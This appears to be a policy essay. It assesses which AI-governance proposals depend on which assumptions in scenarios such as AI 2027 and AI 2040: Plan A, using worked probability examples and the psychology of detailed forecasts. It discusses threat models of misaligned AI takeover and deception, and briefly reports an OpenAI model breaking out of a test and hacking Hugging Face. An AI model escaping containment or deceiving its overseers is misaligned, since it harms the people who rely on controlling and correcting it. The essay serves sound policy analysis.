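Changing one assumption at a time shows which policies depend on it. If China isn't racing, Sullivan and Feldman see little need for a Manhattan Project, and the United States could slow down by itself while safety catches up. If copying is easy, a single national champion has little security value because rivals will soon have whatever it builds. Defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons become more important, and a restraint agreement with China becomes more realistic because both countries would fear the spread of the technology. If AI levels off, the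 competition is mostly about getting American systems adopted at home and abroad. In that case, if copying is also easy and China is racing, secrecy achieves little, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest releasing or widely licensing safe versions of important systems.

The case for a national project therefore needs all three assumptions to be true. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 34 per cent (0.7³). They probably aren't independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. A government might prepare for a project even at 34 per cent, because a world where all three are true is so dangerous.

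They advise officials to choose the world that seems most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the other worlds. Officials should also look for policies that work in several worlds, and note which policies they could reverse and which would do harm if their guess was wrong. They also want officials to have a plan ready for every world, which would keep them from treating one scenario as the forecast.

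The three uncertainties leave out the difficulty of alignment, which is a serious gap. In the small model with a three-month lead, raising p₀ from 0.4 to 0.9 changes the best choice from an agreement to a short pause, yet both cases could occur in the same world, the one where Sullivan and Feldman consider a Manhattan Project. They suggest adding a distinction between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach. Splitting the four superintelligence worlds this way would bring the total to twelve. An official who takes the AI Futures Project's November forecast seriously should add the distinction now.

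### Assumptions and policies

The table applies the substitution test to each assumption and each policy.

| Assumption | Transparency measures | Lab security | National project | Negotiated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Useful at any date; an early one leaves no time for new laws | Changes when labs must start | Load-bearing: an early date leaves no time to organise it, and a late one lets China catch up | Load-bearing: affects whether verification is ready |
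| Takeoff speed | Changes how quickly labs must report | Needed at any speed; a fast takeoff requires it in advance | Load-bearing: much of the case disappears if takeoff lasts ten years | Less urgent if takeoff lasts ten years |
| Difficulty of alignment | Changes what inspectors look for | Useful at any difficulty; most urgent if repairs take a few years at most | Load-bearing: strongest if alignment is easy, and fails if it takes decades | Load-bearing: weak on safety grounds if alignment is easy, and essential if it takes decades |
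| Size of the lead | Little effect | A longer lead justifies more spending to protect it | Load-bearing: the lead has to outlast the repairs | Load-bearing: with a long lead, pausing alone may be enough |
| Whether a lead is decisive | Little effect | Weaker case if it isn't, though theft by terrorists would still matter | Load-bearing: the project loses its main benefit if it isn't | Easier to keep if it isn't, because cheating gains less |
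| How rivals catch up | Affects what labs can safely publish | Load-bearing: security stops theft but not independent discovery | Load-bearing: a project can't keep a lead that rivals copy easily | More attractive to both sides if copying is easy |
| The AI's choice of weapon, or the way spies copy the model | No effect | No effect on whether to have it | No effect | No effect |

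## What detail adds to a plan and does to a reader

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify which weapon the AIs use and how many servers the spies copy the model from, but none of the four policies depends on either detail. The AI Futures Project thinks this much detail helps people find the faults in a plan before anyone relies on it. Psychologists have found that detail can also make an unlikely story seem likely.

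### Writing a plan out as a story

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenged anyone with a plan for AGI to write a plausible scenario in which that plan makes things better. The writer adds the policy to the story, keeps asking what happens next, and checks whether everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their interests. If a country could gain by cheating on a treaty but doesn't, the writer has to explain why or change the plan.

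Some proposals are too vague to supply even the first scene of a scenario. A person who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may find, when they try to write that scene, that they have nothing more specific in mind. The team also quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what a country that beats China to AGI would do with its one-year lead. It could hack Chinese labs, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth, but a scenario has to specify what it does. Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead to pause for safety and then offer China a bargain, so his national project answers this question better than the slogan about winning the race does.

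Other proposals address a different problem. The team imagines a law that makes AI developers liable for harm, and tests it against the moment in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain has to decide what to do about Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. The law doesn't change that decision. The team accepts that it might still help against criminals who misuse AI, but then the law's supporters have to say that this is the threat they mean.

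The best example comes from the team's next scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While drafting it, the team noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story and also changed its real policy priorities. Because the story had dates, the team had to have the equipment ready by the day the pause began, a detail that someone arguing for a pause in general terms can leave out.

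RAND's method starts by looking for unstated assumptions, and the team found one by writing fiction. But a story may need a step that the policy does not. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo denied that his plan requires the new technology. The two governments could send people to each other's data centres to check by touch that the chips are cold. The chips would earn nothing while engineers spent perhaps 6 to 18 months building monitored replacements. Using inspectors instead of the missing devices would therefore preserve the negotiated slowdown but make it far more expensive. The devices are necessary for a slowdown that businesses would tolerate, but perhaps not for one that frightened governments impose in an emergency.

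The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should reject a bid without a blueprint, but a blueprint isn't enough to win the contract. The team also admits that readers can't tell from a story which details its conclusions depend on or how confident the writer is in each, and that writing a story can make the writer overconfident.

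### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the team applied this test to its own advice in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if nobody had intervened. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wanted its scenarios to cover different dates, and that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

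By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint system of regulation to China, which accepts. Both countries declare their chips, let in each other's inspectors and stop all training for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes under four principles:

- Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that the next step is safe.
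- Developers publish nearly all their research, including how they train each model, but customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Governments can undo the build-up of computing power if the agreement collapses.

In the mid-2030s they pause again, once AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Despite the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

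The fourth principle exists because chips would pile up during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had prevented. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as many chips would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as many would make it about ten times as fast. At the tenfold speed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take little more than a month. The plan would fit new data centres with kill switches that both governments can use, and would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The other side could easily seize them there in a crisis, and the owner would rather destroy the chips than lose them.

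Canada and Mongolia are only illustrative, since other vulnerable places would do. The ability to destroy the chips matters more. In the small model of racing, pausing and agreeing, a collapsed agreement had a value of 0.3, and racing from the start had a value of 0.4 when alignment is fairly hard. Kokotajlo expects that if the data centres can be destroyed, a collapse would be no worse than never having made the deal. If the value of a collapse is raised to 0.4 to reflect this, then with a three-month lead the agreement needs a 22 per cent chance of holding to beat pausing alone, instead of 33 per cent.

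Tom Davidson doubts that destroying a cheat's chips would work. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that a delay of days could be fatal and that the cheat could have secretly disabled the switches. He could raise these objections because the plan describes the mechanism instead of only promising to be reversible.

All four policies appear in the scenario. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which Kokotajlo considers useful but not enough to stop the race. A later rule requires labs to publish their research, so they no longer need security to keep research secrets from China. They still need it to protect the weights, partly by giving each data centre a connection so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

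A national project appears in Plan B, one of the alternatives that the team sketches. The United States merges its main labs into one project under the president and tries to sabotage China's AI programme. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, collected the team's estimates for these alternatives:

| Plan | What the United States does | Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Five authors' odds that it happens |
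|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down under a verified agreement with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and uses the longer lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading lab to spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races | 25% | 25–50% |

Another alternative, Plan S, shuts down frontier development altogether. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to break down eventually.

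According to Hamamoto, the team says that the specific estimates aren't load-bearing for its recommendation, although the general picture is. The figures in the table allow a rough check. Suppose the United States has to choose between Plan B and seeking an agreement that China might refuse. If a refusal leads to an all-out race, seeking the agreement is the better choice only if China's chance of accepting is above

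(50 − 25) / (72 − 25) = 53%.

If America would fall back on domestic regulation instead, the threshold is (50 − 45) / (72 − 45), or 19 per cent. Lowering Plan A's own score from 72 to 65 raises these thresholds to 63 and 25 per cent. So the recommendation still holds if Plan A's score is moderately wrong, but it depends heavily on what America does if the talks fail, which the scenario's main story does not have to show.

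Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He told Lawfare that he regretted writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. The deal begins in 2029, but in July 2026 he gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. By that estimate, Plan A had about a 50% chance of starting too late.

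### Assuming the politics

The team puts the odds of Plan A itself at 3 to 15 per cent, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)". By early August, after an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his own figure from 15 to 18 per cent, according to his host on Lawfare. Even if governments adopted the plan, the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to the team's analysis as reported by Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

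Newsletter writer Dave Friedman thinks these odds expose the scenario's central fault. He argues that a story meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Kokotajlo more or less accepts this, telling Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart it.

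It is reasonable to assume that a president wants the plan if the purpose is to find out what would happen next. But Friedman's objection covers much more than the president's first decision. Private companies own the American data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' claims, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. In his view, the story has the American government commanding industry as China's does, and China opening itself to auditors as America would. Both governments would have to keep up these unfamiliar practices for a decade, through changes of leadership.

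The team's tabletop exercises partly support him. Of the roughly 100 it has run, about ten started from the premise that the two governments had informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others. But Kokotajlo recalled that about twice, a new administration came in after a few years and stopped restraining AI development, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

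A negotiated slowdown therefore depends on lasting political support, which is plainly vulnerable. The exercises also show that a game that starts by assuming an agreement can still reveal how the agreement might later fail, though ten games are too few to estimate how often it would.

Kokotajlo generally answers doubts about feasibility by saying that nobody knows what will be feasible. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington understand what politicians would accept now but are bad at predicting what they will accept in a few years, after AI has changed things. Alexander adds that big political changes happen in crises and favour whoever has a plausible plan ready. These are good reasons to write a plan that is unlikely to be adopted, because writing it takes little effort. They don't help an official decide whether to spend years pursuing that plan when a smaller measure has a better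 chance.

Friedman would start with the smaller measures, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This approach may differ less from the plan than it seems to. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, says that partial or badly executed versions would still be good. If Greenblatt is right, a government could begin work on verification and transparency without expecting the rest of the scenario to happen. The political transformation would then be necessary for a delay until 2040, but not for the first steps towards that delay.

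A test also helps only if the planners believe the result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the player commanding the American fleet kept it waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they thought the Americans didn't know the Japanese fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and the battle went much as the game had. The game had exposed a load-bearing assumption, surprise, that the planners wrongly thought wasn't vulnerable.

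### One story or several

A single story can reveal a missing step, but not how a plan would do in a different world. To test that, planners often write a set of scenarios that combine a few uncertainties, much as Sullivan and Feldman did with their eight worlds.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five core scenarios, each with two endings, around two uncertainties: whether automated research drives rapid growth in AI's abilities or gives way to a plateau, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. The UK Government Office for Science also wrote five narratives about AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints people who had high hopes for it. Neither ending of *AI 2027* covers that possibility.

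A reader can carry out the substitution test on such a set by comparing scenarios that differ in only one uncertainty. This works only for differences the writers built in. Alignment difficulty is not one of the two variables in the European set, so comparing its core scenarios can't isolate the effect of alignment. Two variables with two values each make four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way. A reader would have to identify that difference before comparing them.

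Scenarios from different groups are also not independent forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*. If the two groups describe a similar race, their agreement is weaker evidence for such a race than if neither had known about the other.

*AI 2040* sketches its alternative plans from the same starting point in 2029, so the stories vary the policy and hold the world fairly constant, which is the reverse of the substitution test. They show what each policy might achieve in the world the team expects, but not which policy would be best in another world. They do reveal one important American decision, which is whether to let China verify American compliance. Negotiations fail in the stories for Plans B, C and D because the United States refuses, whereas in Plan A it lets the inspectors in.

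Kokotajlo identified two more cruxes when 80,000 Hours asked what would change his recommendation. If he became convinced that governments could make agreements that stay stable for decades, he would lean towards a full shutdown. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world, he would want something faster. A reader can learn more about the assumptions behind Plan A from these two short answers than from pages of narrative.

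Writing a single detailed story is a good way to find assumptions that nobody had noticed, but a set of stories is better for finding out which known assumptions matter, provided the writers varied each one separately.

### How detail changes an estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on detail and probability in 1983, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability that either one happens. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging it higher the conjunction fallacy.

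Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students as outspoken, a former philosophy student and deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail fit Linda's description but made the statement less likely to be true.

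Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of whom worked in forecasting or planning. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events. The estimate for the more detailed event was over three times as high, even though that event couldn't happen without the simpler one.

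No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while the others were given a cause. A story can therefore correct an oversight. Someone who had never considered how a hurried lab might fail to notice its AI lying has good reason to worry more about losing control after reading *AI 2027*. But they would be wrong to think that the theft, the committee's vote and the takeover are together more likely than a loss of control by any route.

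Each development added to a scenario makes the whole less likely, even if every step is likely. Suppose that a scenario has ten developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, which a reader carried along by the story will overestimate. If a policy depends on only three of the ten, the chance that its assumptions hold is 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent. A critic who judges the policy by the 11 per cent figure therefore underrates the case for it.

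Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked people to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. Of those asked instead how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25 per cent made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could use this method by imagining 100 futures in which AI automates research by 2028, counting those in which people lose control, and then counting how many of those also include a theft by China.

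Reading more scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios about the future of countries they studied, such as Canada breaking up or staying together. Thinking about each possibility made it seem more likely, and the experts gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger in the experts who were more open to competing views, and who had generally been the better forecasters.

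A person who reads five incompatible stories about AI and finds each 30 per cent likely has made the same mistake, since the total is 150 per cent. Scaling the figures down in proportion would leave 20 per cent for each, before allowing for futures that nobody wrote about. *AI 2040* partly guards against this by giving odds for all its plans side by side, with a category for anything else.

The AI Futures Project warns in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny that people, including scenario writers, rate easily imagined events as more likely. An author who has spent a year on one future can picture it far more easily than the alternatives. According to Hamamoto, the policy commentator Séb Krier made a related criticism of *AI 2040*, arguing that the format locks in assumptions and makes a story look more coherent than it is.

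A coherent story may also be hard to fault without being likely. The writer Andy Masley, an early reviewer of *AI 2040*, said he had "zero clue" whether several of its premises were true, including very rapid progress and an economy in which AI easily replaces people. But he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions if he took those premises as given. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much less dramatic economic growth, so a reader can reject the premise about the economy and still accept the slowdown.

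Detail can also make people more sceptical. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work, but then decided that this only showed how hard the problem was. Each added step in a plan looks like one more thing that could fail, whereas in a disaster story it seems to explain how the disaster happens. Someone who dismisses Plan A because it needs Canadians to accept Chinese data centres, but finds the race ending of *AI 2027* convincing, may be treating the same kind of detail differently in each.

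### What readers keep

Most people who argue about a long scenario won't have read it. When Plan A appeared, Mowshowitz predicted that the debate would retain only five points: slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor the main sources of computing power, ensure each side can destroy the other's, and expect very fast change anyway. His list is one blogger's impression of a debate, not a measurement. Researchers could measure how detail affects readers by randomly giving people either the full story or a plain list of its assumptions, then asking which policies they support and why.

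Readers remember dates especially easily, as the dispute over the title of *AI 2027* had already shown. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before publication, recommended removing every date after the agreement takes effect, because the pace after that would depend on things that are very hard to predict, such as the speed of alignment research. He also worried that many people would remember only that the plan hands power to AIs by 2040. Mowshowitz thought Ngo meant all the dates, and replied that critics would have mocked a plan without any.

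When a scenario is written as a recommendation, readers also have to work out which parts the authors recommend and which they only predict. In *AI 2040*, the government pays every American a dividend from the new wealth and gives foreigners much less. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team would want foreigners to get more, and that the unequal payments are a prediction of what would happen if a government adopted the idea. As a general rule, he said, everything is a prediction except the main recommendations, which the team lists in a supplement. He felt "a bit bad" that the difference wasn't clearer. Some readers of *AI 2027* also took its forecast of a race as advice to race.

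Mowshowitz's five points leave out the rule that labs publish nearly all their research. Kokotajlo had pushed for this rule against co-authors who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, and he considers it the part of the plan least likely to happen. A plan without it would be close to the one that failed in the team's exercises. In those, the governments limited computing power but couldn't see what anyone was using it for, and they made little progress on alignment before a new administration restarted the race.

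## Do the conclusions rest on a few robust claims?

Someone defending AI 2027 or Situational Awareness could argue that the policy conclusions depend only on a few broad claims, which would hold in many other stories too. On this view, the details only illustrate those claims, so it doesn't matter if readers forget most of the story.

### The case for forgetting the details

Every specific future is improbable because, as Lifland's host on AXRP observed, many unlikely concrete things will happen however the world turns out. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go that year. They call the task impossible but still think it worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan.

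Suppose a thousand different stories about the next ten years each have a 0.03 per cent chance of coming true, and superintelligence arrives in all of them. The chance of superintelligence within ten years is then at least 30 per cent, even though each story is very unlikely. A critic who completely refutes one story lowers that chance by 0.03 percentage points. To lower it much more, the critic has to attack something all the stories share.

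In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised one specific story, the race ending of AI 2027. He supposed that it requires eight unlikely things, such as making AI reliable, inventing a way for it to reason without words, and people giving up without a fight. He gave each a 5 per cent chance, which he thought was generous, and treated them as independent. On these assumptions, the chance that all eight happen is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion.

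That result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent. If each of the eight had an even chance, the total would be 0.4 per cent, a hundred million times higher. Marcus thought it unlikely that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By October 2026, METR's guess was that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so at least one of the developments he thought unlikely deserved a higher probability. The eight are also not independent, because an AI that can do research makes several of the others more likely.

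But the defence is compatible with Marcus's arithmetic. He was estimating the chance of one particular ending, in which machines replace people with tame, human-like creatures within about ten years, and none of the four policies requires that ending. He also accepts the broader claims. He thinks society is unprepared for superhuman AI, and although he highly doubted AGI would arrive in three years, he couldn't promise it wouldn't arrive in ten.

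A claim that holds in many scenarios rules out very little. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020, and from then until January 2026 it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. The claim that AGI might come soon was consistent with his forecasts throughout those five years, but it would also have been consistent with much slower progress than occurred. The concrete predictions in AI 2027 can turn out to be wrong, which is why the team wanted people to check them. But the team can't take credit for the predictions that came true and call the others illustrations unless it said beforehand which were which.

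### What the short lists entail

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a short list of claims: someone will eventually build AGI and superintelligence, this may happen soon, so people should be prepared, and nobody can confidently name the year. The opening of AI 2027 also predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

Aschenbrenner would accept nearly all of these claims. He expects superintelligence within the decade, thinks it will transform the world, and complains in Situational Awareness that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". Yet he wants America to win the race to superintelligence before it negotiates, while the AI Futures Project wants an agreement first. Since both accept the claims, the claims alone can't show which policy is right.

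A negotiated slowdown follows from the list only if alignment needs more time than a race allows, people would use the extra time well, and both governments would keep their word. According to Axios, *AI 2040: Plan A* also assumes that people can slow superintelligence down but not stop it, which is why it proposes a delay instead of a ban. A national project follows only if a lead would be decisive and the winner could control what it had built. For lab security, it is enough to add that a foreign state would try to steal a model and that the theft would do serious harm.

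The list comes closest to supporting transparency measures. If AGI may be near and nobody knows the date, a government that wants to prepare needs to see how fast AI is improving. The list doesn't establish who should disclose what, but filling that gap takes less further argument than getting from "be prepared" to a treaty with China.

The three tenets of "AGI Realism" that close Situational Awareness entail specific policies, because Aschenbrenner included those policies in the second tenet, "America must lead". A reader who agrees with that tenet as he explains it has already accepted the need for lab security and rejected a unilateral pause.

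*Situational Awareness* argues that "America must lead" because liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first, and because only American leadership can realistically make AGI safe. The first reason assumes that a lead would be decisive and that China's AGI would obey Beijing. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China's superintelligence is misaligned, so Xi never really controls it. The second reason assumes that America would spend part of its lead on safety work, although a government that feared China might not. "America must lead" therefore depends on disputed assumptions about the lead and alignment, and it does not hold in most scenarios.

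The other two tenets are easier to accept. If superintelligence is a matter of national security, governments will have to be involved, but they have dealt with nuclear weapons through treaties as well as weapons programmes. Nobody disputes the third tenet, that humanity should not "screw it up". Aschenbrenner adds that the risks are manageable, but this is an assumption about alignment, and Kokotajlo doubts it when companies and countries are racing.

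Aschenbrenner also admits, "Almost certainly I’ve gotten important parts of the story wrong". In his chapter on The Project, he treats a government project as inevitable but its timing, foreign partners and competence as "free variables". He calls competence perhaps the most important of these, and notes that hardly anyone has worked out the project's chain of command or its checks and balances.

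The case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* depends on the project being run competently, so competence can't be treated as an illustrative detail. A project that leaked its secrets or skipped its safety work would fail at both of its intended purposes. Someone who supports a national project because of the three tenets alone doesn't yet know whether it would be worth having.

### What two opposed camps agreed on

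A broad claim is more robust if people who expect completely different futures agree on it. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to absorb AI about as gradually as it absorbed electricity. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

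The statement depends on its definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All five expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one part of a job, another part will become the bottleneck, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually. They also agree that the results would not be normal at all if strong AGI were in use within ten years.

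Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI inside a lab, while *AI 2027* predicts that it will more likely than not arrive within the decade.

The five still agree on almost all of the transparency measures. Under these measures, developers would have to disclose their safety precautions and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would test models during and at the end of training. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and independent researchers would get legal protection to do safety work. Governments would build enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.

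On some other measures, Asterisk shows the two sides agreeing for different reasons:

| Agreed measure | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Develop controls that work even if alignment fails | These help with weaker AI but will probably fail against superhuman AI, so solving alignment is essential | Alignment helps, and other controls will help manage AI's effects |
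| Don't let current AI run critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | People might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe | Controlling AI will remain a job for people |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Automating AI research could cause one | Bottlenecks outside the lab should prevent one, but they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself |

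This is a substitution test based on real people's views. The case for transparency holds whether takeoff is fast or slow, and whether AI becomes superintelligent or just a very useful tool. This is the best available evidence for the defence that the scenarios' details are only illustrative, at least for transparency policy.

Of the four policies, the statement includes only the proposal that companies publish information about capabilities, safety methods, incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models. It doesn't include a national project, a negotiated slowdown or a call for labs to protect their weights from foreign spies. It is compatible with protecting weights, though, since companies could publish all of that information without giving their weights away.

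That doesn't show the other three are wrong. A joint statement leaves out whatever either side disputes, and this one is mostly about the next few years. The policies it leaves out do need extra assumptions, though. The treaty that Kokotajlo and Larsen proposed eight months later is an emergency measure against an AI that could become superhuman inside a lab within a few years, a development Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect.

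These five people also do not represent the whole debate. Neither Aschenbrenner nor anyone who opposes regulating AI took part. Two groups that both worry about AI companies can agree on a claim that is still controversial in Congress.

All five predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* writers agreed "only barely". By November 2026, about a year later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought AGI might well arrive before 2028. The agreed measures don't depend on AGI arriving later, and an earlier arrival makes them more urgent. But the agreement that AI is normal until strong AGI arrives matters much less if strong AGI is only a year or two away.

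### Strong policies and weak claims

The usual complaint against the defence is that its users argue for a drastic policy with a vivid story, but when someone attacks the story, they say they only meant that something like it might happen. One commenter on Titotal's critique found it reasonable to say that nobody should dismiss a 2027 takeoff out of hand, but much less defensible to conclude that a large share of the world's money, or even of charitable money, should go into planning for AGI in 2027.

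The complaint fits Aschenbrenner better than the *AI 2027* team. Aschenbrenner writes that the government will of course take over "If we are at all right about what we think we are building". The government would hardly ignore a company that had built a superintelligence, whatever the year, but it could respond by inspecting the company, regulating it or talking to Beijing. Being "at all right" about the technology isn't enough to justify a response as specific as merging the labs to win a race.

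In their reply to Titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo defended a modest conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their later plan to delay superintelligence doesn't rest on that conclusion alone, because they argued for the plan in a separate scenario. Their supporters may be less careful and rely only on the modest conclusion. A simple check is to ask supporters what they would still recommend if only the modest claims were true.

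When the stakes are high, weak claims are enough to justify cheap preparations such as audits, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Many would apply the same reasoning to drastic policies, but the case for those also has to account for the harm they could do if the claims are wrong.

Let p be the chance that dangerous AI arrives early, G the good a policy does if it does arrive, and H the harm the policy does if it doesn't. The policy is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that p has to be above

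H / (G + H).

The figures for G and H in the table are invented. For a slowdown, H is mostly the growth and medical progress that people give up. For a national project, it is the money spent and the increased risk of a conflict with China. The last column is for the case where each policy has a 40 per cent chance of backfiring, which means increasing the danger by as much as it was meant to reduce it. The expected good then falls from G to 0.6G − 0.4G, or 0.2G.

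| Policy | G | H | Chance of danger needed | Chance needed if the policy may backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency measures | 50 | 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Lab security | 60 | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Negotiated slowdown | 300 | 40 | 12% | 40% |
| National project | 200 | 30 | 13% | 43% |

If dangerous AI has a 15 per cent chance of arriving early, all four policies are worthwhile provided they work as intended, but only transparency remains worthwhile if each might backfire. A modest probability of danger therefore justifies a drastic policy only if we are also fairly confident that the policy would help. If backfiring is as likely as success, the expected benefit is zero however probable the danger is. Assuming a worse catastrophe doesn't change this, because it raises the harm from a backfire as much as the benefit from a success.

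Lab security surely has less than a 40 per cent chance of backfiring. The chance could be that high for a national project, which might push China into a faster race or reach an uncontrollable AI sooner. A slowdown could backfire if the agreement collapsed after chips had piled up for years. The likelihood of these outcomes depends on how hard alignment is, how fast takeoff is and how large the lead is. So although the weak claims give a government a reason to act, it needs the disputed claims to choose a policy.

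Marcus argues that the story in AI 2027 can backfire by making AGI look imminent, which helps the labs raise money, and by depicting a conflict with China, which strengthens hawks in both countries. He has no measurements of either effect. But if he is right, a writer can't defend the Chinese rival as just an illustration, because it influences readers even if no policy depends on it. Marcus would prefer a global research effort on AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

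### Acting on a flawed model

Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a rough model presented as rigorous research, but not to rough models or science fiction in themselves. The six curves in the critique put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never, so Titotal advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could backfire if they were badly wrong.

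A blogger who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but not the advice. Most people are doing nothing about AI, so in the blogger's view the few who overreact to *AI 2027* are a strange group to worry about. The blogger argued that doing nothing is also a bet, because someone who stays in their present job is assuming, without saying so, that it will still be a good choice. People who had acted on the scenario were doing things like saving less or delaying children by a few years. The blogger thought a talented student who left university to work on alignment would be fine even if AGI took decades.

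The blogger doubted that robust plans exist for government policy, because what is politically possible in the next two to five years is very different from what is possible in two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI soon should perhaps work with the current administration at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years should spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise might do badly in both cases. Even weak evidence about the date could therefore be worth acting on, since waiting for better evidence uses up the time available if AGI arrives early.

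This argument is convincing for individuals, who can usually recover from a bad career decision, but less so for governments, which can't easily recover from a crash programme that has cost trillions and alarmed China. The claim that no good middle path exists is also too strong, because the joint statement contains several measures that make sense whether AGI arrives early or late. The claim is more plausible for a treaty or a national project, which can come too late if AGI arrives early and do needless harm if it arrives late.

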